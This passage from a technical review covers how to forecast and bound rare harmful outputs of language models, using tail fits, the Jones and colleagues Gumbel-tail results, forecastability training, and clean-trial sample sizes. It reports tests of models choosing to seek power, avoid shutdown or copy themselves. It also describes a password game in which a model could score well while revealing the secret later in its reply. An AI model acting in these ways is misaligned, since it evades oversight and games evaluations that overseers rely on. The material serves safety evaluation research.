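Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. The scores at these two points are −1.933 and −1.527, which give a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. For one query in 100,000, log n is 11.51 and Q(n) is −0.716, which converts to an elicitation probability of 0.13.

The same calculation is simpler in terms of −log p, which falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, as the queries become ten times rarer. On the straight line, each further factor of ten reduces it by another third, first to 3.07 and then to 2.05, so p is exp(−2.05), or 0.13. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 0.99 instead. It would also give 0.97 for one query in 100, where the value in the data is 0.001.

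The paper's lognormal baseline assumes that the scores are normally distributed. A normal curve through the same two points has a mean of −3.17 and a standard deviation of 0.53. Under this curve, one query in 100,000 has a score of at least −0.90, which is 4.26 standard deviations above the mean and corresponds to a probability of 0.085.

| Elicitation probability exceeded by | Straight line | Normal scores |
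|---|---|---|
| 1 query in 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 query in 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 query in 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 1 query in 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.085 |
| 1 query in 1 million | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 1 query in 1 billion | 0.67 | 0.37 |

If the developer's limit for the riskiest query in 100,000 is an elicitation probability of 10%, the model crosses it under the straight line but not under the normal curve. As with the severity scores, the line and the curve differ more in their exceedance probabilities. Under the line, one query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, compared with one in 181,000 under the normal curve. For an elicitation probability above 50%, the estimates are one in 47 million and one in 72 billion.

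Extreme value theory cannot be used to determine which curve is right, because the maximum of normally distributed scores also tends to a Gumbel distribution. Both columns of the table are therefore consistent with the theorem. The normal curve bends away from the straight line so slowly that a few high scores would seldom be enough to distinguish the two.

The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the data. If the probability exceeded by one query in 1,000 were 0.008 instead of 0.01, the straight line would put the probability exceeded by one query in 100,000 at 0.095, below the limit. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the 1-in-1,000 value depends mostly on the one or two highest scores. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but all ten come from the same small sample.

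### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a key word within it, as the elicitation probability, because they could compute this without sampling many responses. They split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Because they had measured every query, they could compare each forecast with the true maximum.

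The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, so the main results describe systems from 2024. The scores of later models may have tails of a different shape.

The researchers also forecast aggregate risk, the probability that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers each of n queries once. If pᵢ is the probability that the response to query i shows the behaviour, the aggregate risk is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which can be high even if every pᵢ is low. For example, if each of 100,000 queries had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk would be 63%.

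The queries in a second group of tests were multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and measured the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

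| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fraction of system prompts with a probability above 0.5, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The errors were mostly in very small probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases. For the average error to be 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore faces a considerable risk of a very large error.

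The Gumbel-tail method underestimated in 34% of cases, and the lognormal method in 72%. Underestimates give developers a false sense of security, so this difference favours the Gumbel-tail method more clearly than the average errors do. But an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts were biased upward.

The Gumbel-tail method's advantage also depended on the size of the evaluation. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, its average error was 2.15, compared with 2.10 for the lognormal. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average errors were 1.29 and 2.03. The ten highest scores out of 100 are the top tenth of the sample, which may still be in the bulk of the distribution.

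The lognormal baseline was fitted to every score and the straight line to only the ten highest, so these results don't show that the straight line is a better shape than the normal curve. In the worked example, where both curves pass through the same two high quantiles, their forecasts at 1 in 100,000 differ by a factor of only 1.5. Much of the baseline's error may therefore have come from fitting the bulk of the scores. Fitting the normal curve to the ten highest scores as well would have been a fairer comparison of shapes.

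One test more closely resembled a judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and measured the elicitation probability, which is the share of responses that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In some cases, the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the deployment set. The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of these cases, so a developer using it would have missed a quarter of the crossings. The 75% figure doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

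Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to chance, and that an evaluation set may be too small to contain any of the extreme tail. Their forecasts have no error bars. They tested deployments at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation, and always drew both sets of queries from the same source. Real attackers adapt their queries to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. In the worked example, though, extending the forecast from 100,000 queries to a billion widens the gap between the curves from 4 percentage points to 29.

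### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into one part that differs between models only in scale and other parts that depend on the shape of each model's tail.

The common part is noise with an upward bias. The ith highest of m scores has an estimated exceedance probability of i/(m + 1). Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a figure that Jones and colleagues used this formula. The estimate is right on average, but the method fits its logarithm, which is not. In a large evaluation, the top score is on average rarer than the formula implies by 0.58 on the natural-log scale, or a factor of 1.8. For the tenth-highest score, the difference is only 0.05. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with rarity, and the forecast tends to be too high. This may explain why only 34% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were underestimates. A different formula would remove the bias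 but not the noise.

A straight-line forecast leaves out any curvature, so it overestimates the extremes if the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, as with normal scores, and underestimates them if the tail is heavier.

The most serious error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in 100 million. An evaluation of a million prompts would most likely contain none like that, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about 100. If the other prompts carry no information about these rare ones, no method can forecast the rare prompts' scores from the evaluation, however well it fits the ten highest scores. The limit theorems still hold, because a mixture of common and rare queries is itself a distribution, but the sample is too small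 to reach the part of the tail that matters.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues had mostly found overestimates, but on queries that a model had written from a fixed set of instructions. Such queries are probably more alike than those of real users, so a small sample would be less likely to miss an important kind of query. If that is the explanation, the 34% figure is weak evidence about how often the method would underestimate risk in deployment.

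### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Ordinary safety training may not reduce this error, because it can lower every score without making the tail straighter.

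A model could also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore lets a score contribute to training only when that contribution would lower the score.

They tested this version in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and in a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps. In both, they made one dangerous kind of task so rare that the evaluation set usually lacked it. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the grid. In the grid, ordinary training to improve the agent's performance did about as well, with a factor of 15. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the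 factors in the grid were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

A version that changed the model much less reduced the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new tasks were of the same kinds as those in training. Training also needs a very large set of scored tasks, so it can't straighten the part of the tail that comes from kinds of failure nobody has sampled. The model might also learn to score well without becoming safer. In the password game, the score depended only on the first word-piece of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original revealed the password in 388, and the trained version in none. An outside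 evaluator who receives a finished model can't retrain it, but could ask whether the developer had made such checks.

### Forecasts for unseen queries

The probability of one fixed harmful answer is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, because a model can give the same information in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer directly, using a form of importance sampling that draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. This improves the input to a forecast without assuming anything about the tail across queries.

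They then forecast the risk on queries that the estimates had not covered. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

To test this, Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. They put 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries in an evaluation set and the rest in a deployment set. The forecasts matched the observed risk well at several levels of τ.

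This success is partly due to an easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. If the researchers split the paraphrases individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the deployment set also had a paraphrase in the evaluation set. But rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so paraphrases were not interchangeable.

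The formula also gives zero probability to values above the highest one observed. As an illustration, if one of about 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries will exceed it, but if none does, it gives a 0% chance. Angell and colleagues mention the three limiting families but don't use them here. They suggest that their estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which extend beyond the observed data.

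### Measured tails of error severity

The Gutenberg–Richter law in seismology is similar to the straight-line assumption. Under this law, the logarithm of the number of earthquakes above a given magnitude falls in a straight line as the magnitude rises. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) applies the law to factual errors by language models. Each of 21 open-weight models answered 10,000 questions, and other language models scored every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication) in steps of 0.5.

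Wang fitted five families of distributions to the errors. A stretched exponential, which is a Weibull with k below 1, fitted best for 13 models, an exponential for four, and a power law with a cut-off for four. Neither a lognormal nor a pure power law fitted best for any model. Because scores can't exceed 4, the results describe how quickly errors become rarer as scores increase up to that limit, and can't establish a heavy tail in the sense of extreme value theory.

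In a test planned in advance, Wang fitted the slope to errors on the two easiest levels of questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors (scores of at least 3) on the two hardest. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average (0.92 and 0.96), but harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity. An evaluator could therefore estimate the tail's shape correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because deployment has a different mix of questions. The predictions ranked the models better than chance, but the rank correlation of 0.44 fell short of Wang's target of 0.75.

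The scores were also uncertain. In a manual check of 340 items, a third of the answers that the judges had scored 2.0 deserved a lower score. Merging the nine possible scores into five changed the ranking of models by slope so much that its correlation with the original ranking was only 0.16.

The choice of where the tail begins had an even larger effect. Under Wang's default method, which sets a separate starting point for each model, larger models had heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. With a starting point of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84, so larger models appeared to have lighter tails. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, while catastrophic fabrications make up a larger share of their errors.

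This also complicates the study's main example, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate but very different slopes. With language models as judges, the default method fitted DeepSeek's slope to all its errors but Ministral's only to those scoring at least 2.5. The difference in slopes may therefore be at least partly due to which errors each fit included.

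## The view that evaluations are too small to establish a tail's shape

In a June 2026 paper, Zhou argues that claims about tail shape are often as fragile as the contrast between DeepSeek and Ministral. Zhou sets out conditions for such claims and applies them to four language models. Three apparent findings did not meet them, though a less careful researcher could have published any of the three.

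### The question and the gates

Zhou asked whether an evaluator can learn anything from the tail index ξ that they couldn't learn from two simpler statistics, the mean severity score and the average of the worst tenth of scores. Two models could match on both and still differ in ξ, and in the earlier severity example, changing ξ from 0 to 0.3 reversed the verdict.

Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five "gates", conditions that the data on a pair of models must meet before anyone compares their tails.

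1. Equal means. The 95% interval for the difference in mean severity must lie entirely within a tolerance of 0.10 on a logit scale, or roughly a 10% change in a typical toxicity score.
2. Equal tail averages. The interval for the difference between the averages of the worst tenth must lie within a tolerance of 0.20, or about 22%.
3. Enough exceedances. Each model needs at least 500 scores above the cut-off where the tail begins.
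4. Goodness of fit. An Anderson–Darling test, which is especially sensitive to misfit at the ends of a distribution, must not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level.
5. Stability. Moving the cut-off by two percentiles in either direction must change each model's ξ by less than 0.05.

A pair that clears all five gates passes only if the 95% intervals for the two tail indices do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

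The gates for means and tail averages require positive evidence that the models are alike. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it can miss a large difference in a small sample and flag a trivial one in a large sample.

### How many observations a claim needs

With n exceedances, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an evaluator therefore needs

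n ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

exceedances per model. Zhou's table gives the results for ξ near zero, counting the top 5% of scores as the tail.

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

Detecting a difference in ξ takes more data when tails are heavier. At ξ = 0.9, the formula gives about 5,660 exceedances for a difference of 0.10, or about 113,000 prompts. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has only 50 scores in its top 5%, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.56, which is more than the gap of 0.5 between an exponential tail and a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2.

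Even these figures are lower bounds, because Zhou's pass criteria are stricter than the test behind the formula. Zhou checked these criteria on synthetic tails with known indices. When the true difference was zero, at most 4% of pairs passed. When it was 0.15, 79% passed with 1,000 exceedances and 90% with 1,500. When it was exactly 0.10, the pass rate levelled off near 46%, since about half the estimates fall below the required 0.10 by chance.

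Averages also need more data than evaluators often collect. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on a public leaderboard were statistically unresolved. *Finite-Sample Precision Limits for Expected Shortfall Forecast Comparisons* (2026), a preprint, points out that the precision of an average of the worst scores depends on the number of observations in the tail. Two of Zhou's pairs had similar tail averages but failed the second gate because their intervals were too wide, even with 30,000 prompts per model.

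### Three false positives

Zhou tested four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard benchmark, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the numerical inputs of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and its estimated ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Each pilot estimate came from only 100 exceedances, and by Zhou's formula the standard error of the pilot difference was about 0.25, nearly as large as the difference itself. The two 95% intervals (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33) also overlapped, which was another reason to doubt the difference. All four pilot conditions passed the goodness-of-fit test, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86, but generalized Pareto distributions with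 very different indices can all fit 100 points, so passing did not show that the estimates were precise.

The full runs appeared to show very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.91 and 1.21 at the 95th percentile. But their values, like Wang's severity scores, have an upper limit, so the true ξ can't be positive. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, the estimate was 1.21 at the 95th percentile but −1.01 at the 99th, where 14% of the exceedances lay above 0.9. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits at the 95th percentile. It did not reject the fit for Qwen, although that fit's ξ of 0.91 was also impossible.

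Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, all four models now passed the goodness-of-fit test, and ξ ranged from −0.18 to 0.00. Zhou concludes that the heavy tails were an artefact of the bound.

Besides removing the bound, the logit transform changes the tail's shape. Most of the scores were far below 1, where the logit is nearly the logarithm, and taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one. The raw scores may well have followed something like a Pareto distribution until they approached 1. "Heavy-tailed" therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the scale and the cut-off. The choice of scale affects the threshold verdict less, because a toxicity score above 0.9 is the same event as a logit above 2.2.

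The third false positive appeared on the logit scale, when Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five cut-offs. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair passed at the other four cut-offs. In a wider scan, each model's estimate varied across cut-offs with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, so a difference of 0.139 at a single cut-off was weak evidence. The difference also failed the stability gate. Qwen's estimate barely changed between the 97th and 99th percentiles, from 0.008 to −0.004, so the instability must have come from the 95th.

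### What the negative result supports

Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were also the only pair with equal means and tail averages. At the 99th percentile their indices differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes that the study detected no difference of the required size, but does not claim that none exists.

The result is even weaker because the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's own gate requires. With 300, the formula gives 80% power only for differences of 0.23 or more. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data, because all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test there. The comparison is better evidence that the data were insufficient to settle the question than that the tails were alike.

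The study covers one toxicity benchmark and four small open models. Zhou tried a second severity score, based on how low a probability a language model assigned to each completion, but the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit it for any model. The highest scores came from a mixture of code, boilerplate and stray end markers. No genuine difference has yet passed the gates on real data. But the sample-size formula does not depend on the benchmark or model size, so it applies wherever the generalized Pareto distribution fits.

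Wang reached the opposite conclusion about error severity, reporting that 85 of 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different tail slopes when humans rated the answers. That count is hard to reconcile with the human ratings, which covered only 15 models (105 pairs) and about 35 answers from each. When language models judged the answers, the count was about 30. Wang required only 30 exceedances per model. Raising the minimum to 200 reduced the count to 10, but it also reduced the number of models from 21 to 9, so the share of pairs that differed rose from 14% to 28%.

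The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a tail's scale is much easier to estimate than its shape. Wang calculates the slope from how far errors exceed the cut-off on average, which measures the tail's scale if its shape is exponential. Zhou's models also differed in scale, since five of the six pairs failed the gates for equal means or equal tail averages.

### Choosing between candidate tails

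Instead of estimating ξ, an evaluator can fit several named distributions and see which fits the data best. The simplest way is to plot the data against each fit. A probability plot compares the observed and fitted shares of scores below each level, and a quantile plot compares the observed and fitted levels at each share. Quantile plots show the tail more clearly, and Zhou's quantile plot made it obvious that Mistral-Nemo's scores crowded near 1.

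The highest points on such a plot are also the least reliable. In a sample of 200, the 95% range for the true exceedance probability of the highest score runs from 1 in 55 to 1 in 7,900. For the severity scores in the earlier example, the corresponding ranges for the highest score are 7.7 to 36 under the lognormal and 8.8 to 135 under the log-logistic. A highest score of 20 would fit either distribution, and only a score well above 36 would be strong evidence against the lognormal.

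Straight lines on log-log axes are especially misleading. In the earlier synthetic test by Clauset and colleagues, samples of 100 from all three distributions looked roughly straight. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that fitting a line to such a plot can give grossly wrong results, though the size of the error depends on how the data are plotted. When Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, lines fitted to histograms gave exponents of 1.39 and 1.19, while a line fitted to the ranked values gave 2.487. The standard error reported for the last estimate was 0.0003, about a fortieth of the actual error, because neighbouring points on a ranked plot are not independent.

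A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data are compatible with one candidate distribution. Clauset and colleagues simulate many samples from the fitted power law, fit a power law to each sample, and reject the power law if no more than 10% of the simulated samples fit worse than the real data. Such tests can rule out some tail shapes, but very few when there are few observations.

*Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) measured how often eight tests reject an exponential distribution when the data follow a Student's t-distribution. With 4 degrees of freedom, the t-distribution has a heavy tail (ξ = 0.25), but the tests rejected the exponential in 23–48% of samples of 500. With 10 degrees of freedom, the tail is lighter (ξ = 0.10), but the tests rejected the exponential 71–99% of the time, presumably because the bulk of the distribution looks less like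 an exponential. A rejection is therefore not always evidence about the tail. Very heavy tails are easier to detect, and *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (2010) reports high power against Pareto distributions with exponents of 1 and 2, and lower power as the exponent rises and the tail gets lighter.

A likelihood-ratio test compares two candidate distributions by fitting both, calculating the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods, and estimating how much that number would vary by chance. The logarithm's sign shows which candidate fits better, and a large p-value means that the data favour neither. The test's main advantage is that it can leave the question undecided. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, choosing by the sign alone often confused power laws with lognormals at moderate sample sizes, and allowing an "undecided" result reduced the errors to a few in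 a thousand.

On real data, the test often could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Of 24 data sets that researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, 17 were consistent with one. But the test ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law didn't fit that one either. For the 580 largest US cities, the test clearly rejected the exponential but could not distinguish the power law from the lognormal (p = 0.93). Few AI evaluations have that many observations in the tail. When the test can't separate two shapes, Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a mechanism that would produce one and not the other.

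Information criteria score each candidate by its likelihood minus a penalty for its number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln n − 2 ln L for a distribution with k parameters, a sample of n and a maximum likelihood L, and it selects the candidate with the lowest value. The penalty is useful for comparing a flexible curve with a simple one, but the lognormal and the log-logistic both have two parameters, so the penalties cancel and the BIC reduces to a likelihood ratio without a p-value. It always selects a candidate, even if the data can't distinguish between them. If the evaluator fits every observation, 95% of the observations that determine the selection lie below the 95th percentile.

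### Averaging over the candidates

An evaluator who can't choose between the candidate distributions can give each one a weight and take the weighted average of their exceedance probabilities. In the severity example, the lognormal puts 0.0011 of scores above 20 and the log-logistic puts 0.0041 there. With equal weights, the average is 0.0026, which is over the tolerance of 0.002. The average falls below the tolerance if the log-logistic gets less than about 30% of the weight.

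At a threshold of 100, the heavier tail dominates. The log-logistic probability there is about 170 times the lognormal one, so even with a weight of 10% it supplies 95% of the average. To keep the average within the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000, its weight would have to be below 4%. Wang treats a lead of more than 6 in BIC as decisive. If the lognormal led by exactly 6, the usual conversion to weights would leave 4.7% on the log-logistic, and the averaged verdict would still be "over the limit". (All these figures are illustrative.)

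*How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) takes this reasoning to its limit, arguing that a variable that might follow a power law should be treated as if it does, with the lowest exponent considered possible. This is right for a sufficiently distant threshold, because the heaviest-tailed candidate with any weight eventually dominates the average. At a threshold of 20, however, the weights still matter, and the rule would discard the data's evidence about them. The rule also makes the verdict depend on the heaviest-tailed curve that someone thought to include. Averaging makes the uncertainty visible but can't supply the missing tail observations. Reporting the weight at which the verdict reverses, a simple form of tipping-point analysis, is more informative than reporting the average alone.

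### The forecasters' reply

Researchers who forecast tails can answer that they don't need a precise estimate of ξ. The Gumbel-tail method fixes the shape in advance, so they can test its forecasts against held-out data. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The severity example supports part of this reply. Suppose the scores really have the exponential tail from the earlier calculation, with a probability of 0.0012 above 20. An evaluator who estimates both scale and shape needs about 350 exceedances, or 7,000 scores, before the 95% interval falls below the tolerance of 0.002. One who assumes an exponential shape needs about 200. Both are far fewer than the 1,570 per model needed to detect a difference of 0.10 in ξ, because the threshold is not very far beyond the data.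 At a threshold of 100, an error of just 0.05 in ξ would change the estimated probability more than a thousandfold. (These figures are also illustrative.)

Held-out accuracy is also a limited test of a tail's shape. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that two forecasts with nearly equal average scores can have very different tails. For example, mixing a one-in-a-million share of a Pareto distribution into a normal forecast would make its tail heavy but barely change its average score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, studied conditions under which no scoring rule can identify certain features of a tail. This is a smaller problem when forecasting the probability of exceeding a fixed level, because later data can test that forecast. But testing a forecast for one query in 90,000 requires at least tens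 of thousands of measured queries, and an evaluator who already has them for the model in question has little need for the forecast.

In practice, the evaluator relies on how accurate forecasts have been for other models and behaviours. That record can support a verdict when the forecast is much more than a factor of ten from the threshold, but not when the two are close. Even in the favourable test of forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, about one forecast in seven missed by more than a factor of ten.

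## The view that no shape should be assumed: bounds and direct sampling

An evaluator who distrusts every fitted tail can instead count how often a system crosses the threshold. Each trial has only two outcomes, so the evaluator doesn't need to fit a curve, but the number of trials required rises steeply as the tolerated rate of crossings falls.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, meaning one with no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the limit in general form as 1 − α^(1/n), with α = 0.05 here. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur calculates that a clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench,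 a widely used safety benchmark, puts the harm rate below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

In the severity example, showing that at most 1 response in 500 scores above 20 takes 1,497 responses with no such score. If the log-logistic is right, the system is over the tolerance and has only a 0.2% chance of passing this test. But if the lognormal is right, an acceptable system still fails 81% of the time, because 1,497 responses contain 1.6 such scores on average. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 13,000 responses and must allow up to 17 scores above 20. (All calculations on the severity example are illustrative.)

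A sequential test reduces the cost by letting the evaluator stop early. In Wald's version, the evaluator chooses an unacceptable rate p₀ and a lower rate p₁, and after n responses with S failures calculates

L = S ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

With p₀ = 0.002 and p₁ = 0.0011, each clean response adds 0.0009 to L and each failure subtracts 0.60. For error rates of 5% and 20%, the evaluator clears the system when L reaches 2.77 and gives up when it falls to −1.56. If the true rate is 0.0011, the test takes about 7,900 responses on average.

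That saving of nearly 40% agrees with a general result from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which defines absence as a true success rate below a stated threshold. The paper finds that a sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It also corrects for testing several capabilities at once. With the simplest correction, an evaluator who checks ten capabilities tests each at 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each from 3/p to 5.3/p. When the paper applies its tests to published data, several widely cited reports of missing capabilities turn out to have too few trials for the thresholds in their own policy claims.

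### What a clean benchmark supports

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

The table gives the number of prompts that Kaur calculates for several standards of evidence.

| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
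|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Under 5% chance of a clean run at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench meets the first three standards at a harm rate of 1% and none of them at 0.1%. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, a result with no harmful responses can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that may be rarer than this, Kaur recommends that evaluators rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate is half the old model's rate of 1%.

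The right standard depends on prior beliefs and on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs evidence that lowers those odds by a factor of 100 before approving release.

Kaur also finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This is a weaker defence of benchmarks than it sounds, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one suggests a lower rate. At a rate of 0.01%, one harmful output counts against the model and carries 26 times as much evidence as a clean run.

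A campaign by skilled attackers can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts from a fixed list. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence that the model is acceptable. The evaluator therefore has to estimate both rates, the first by running the campaign on a model known to have the capability. Kaur warns against counting each prompt within a campaign as a trial, because the attacker chooses each one based on the last.

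### Bounds from a mean and a variance

Counting fails when the threshold is so high that no feasible sample would reach it. Two classical inequalities limit the probability beyond any level using only summary statistics. For a quantity that can't be negative, Markov's inequality is

P(X ≥ x) ≤ mean/x

Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance. For a level t above the mean,

P(X − mean ≥ t) ≤ variance/(variance + t²)

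The lognormal in the severity example has a mean of 1.61 and a variance of 4.18. Markov's inequality limits the probability of a score above 20 to 8.1%. Cantelli's inequality, with t = 20 − 1.61 = 18.39, lowers the limit to 4.18/(4.18 + 338), or 1.2%. That is still 11 times the lognormal's actual probability of 0.11% and six times the tolerance. With this mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality would show compliance only for thresholds above 47.

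Cantelli's inequality gives the tightest bound possible without further information, because a distribution with two possible values reaches it exactly. Knowing the third moment (the average of the cubed scores) would lower the bound at 20 only to 0.93%.

The bound also assumes that the tail is light enough for the variance to be finite. The log-logistic's variance is infinite, because its exponent of 1.83 is below 2. Any sample from it still has a finite variance, which an evaluator could put into the formula without noticing the problem. The evaluator would then have no grounds for calling the result a guarantee. The error would still be harmless at a threshold of 20, since the log-logistic probability exceeds the bound calculated from the lognormal's variance only at scores above about 4,400.

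Even saying that a score has a finite mean is an assumption about its tail. If one response in a million scored 10 million, the mean would rise by 10, but 99.9% of samples of 1,000 would include no such response. This problem doesn't arise when the score has a known maximum, as toxicity scores between 0 and 1 do, or when the measure is a count of failures.

### Worst cases within a restricted class

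An evaluator can allow a whole class of tails and report the worst case, which is a middle course between fitting a single curve and assuming nothing. Lam and Mottet (*Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, 2015) allow any tail whose density is convex beyond a chosen cut-off, meaning the curve falls more and more gradually and has no bumps. All the common textbook distributions meet this condition far enough into the tail.

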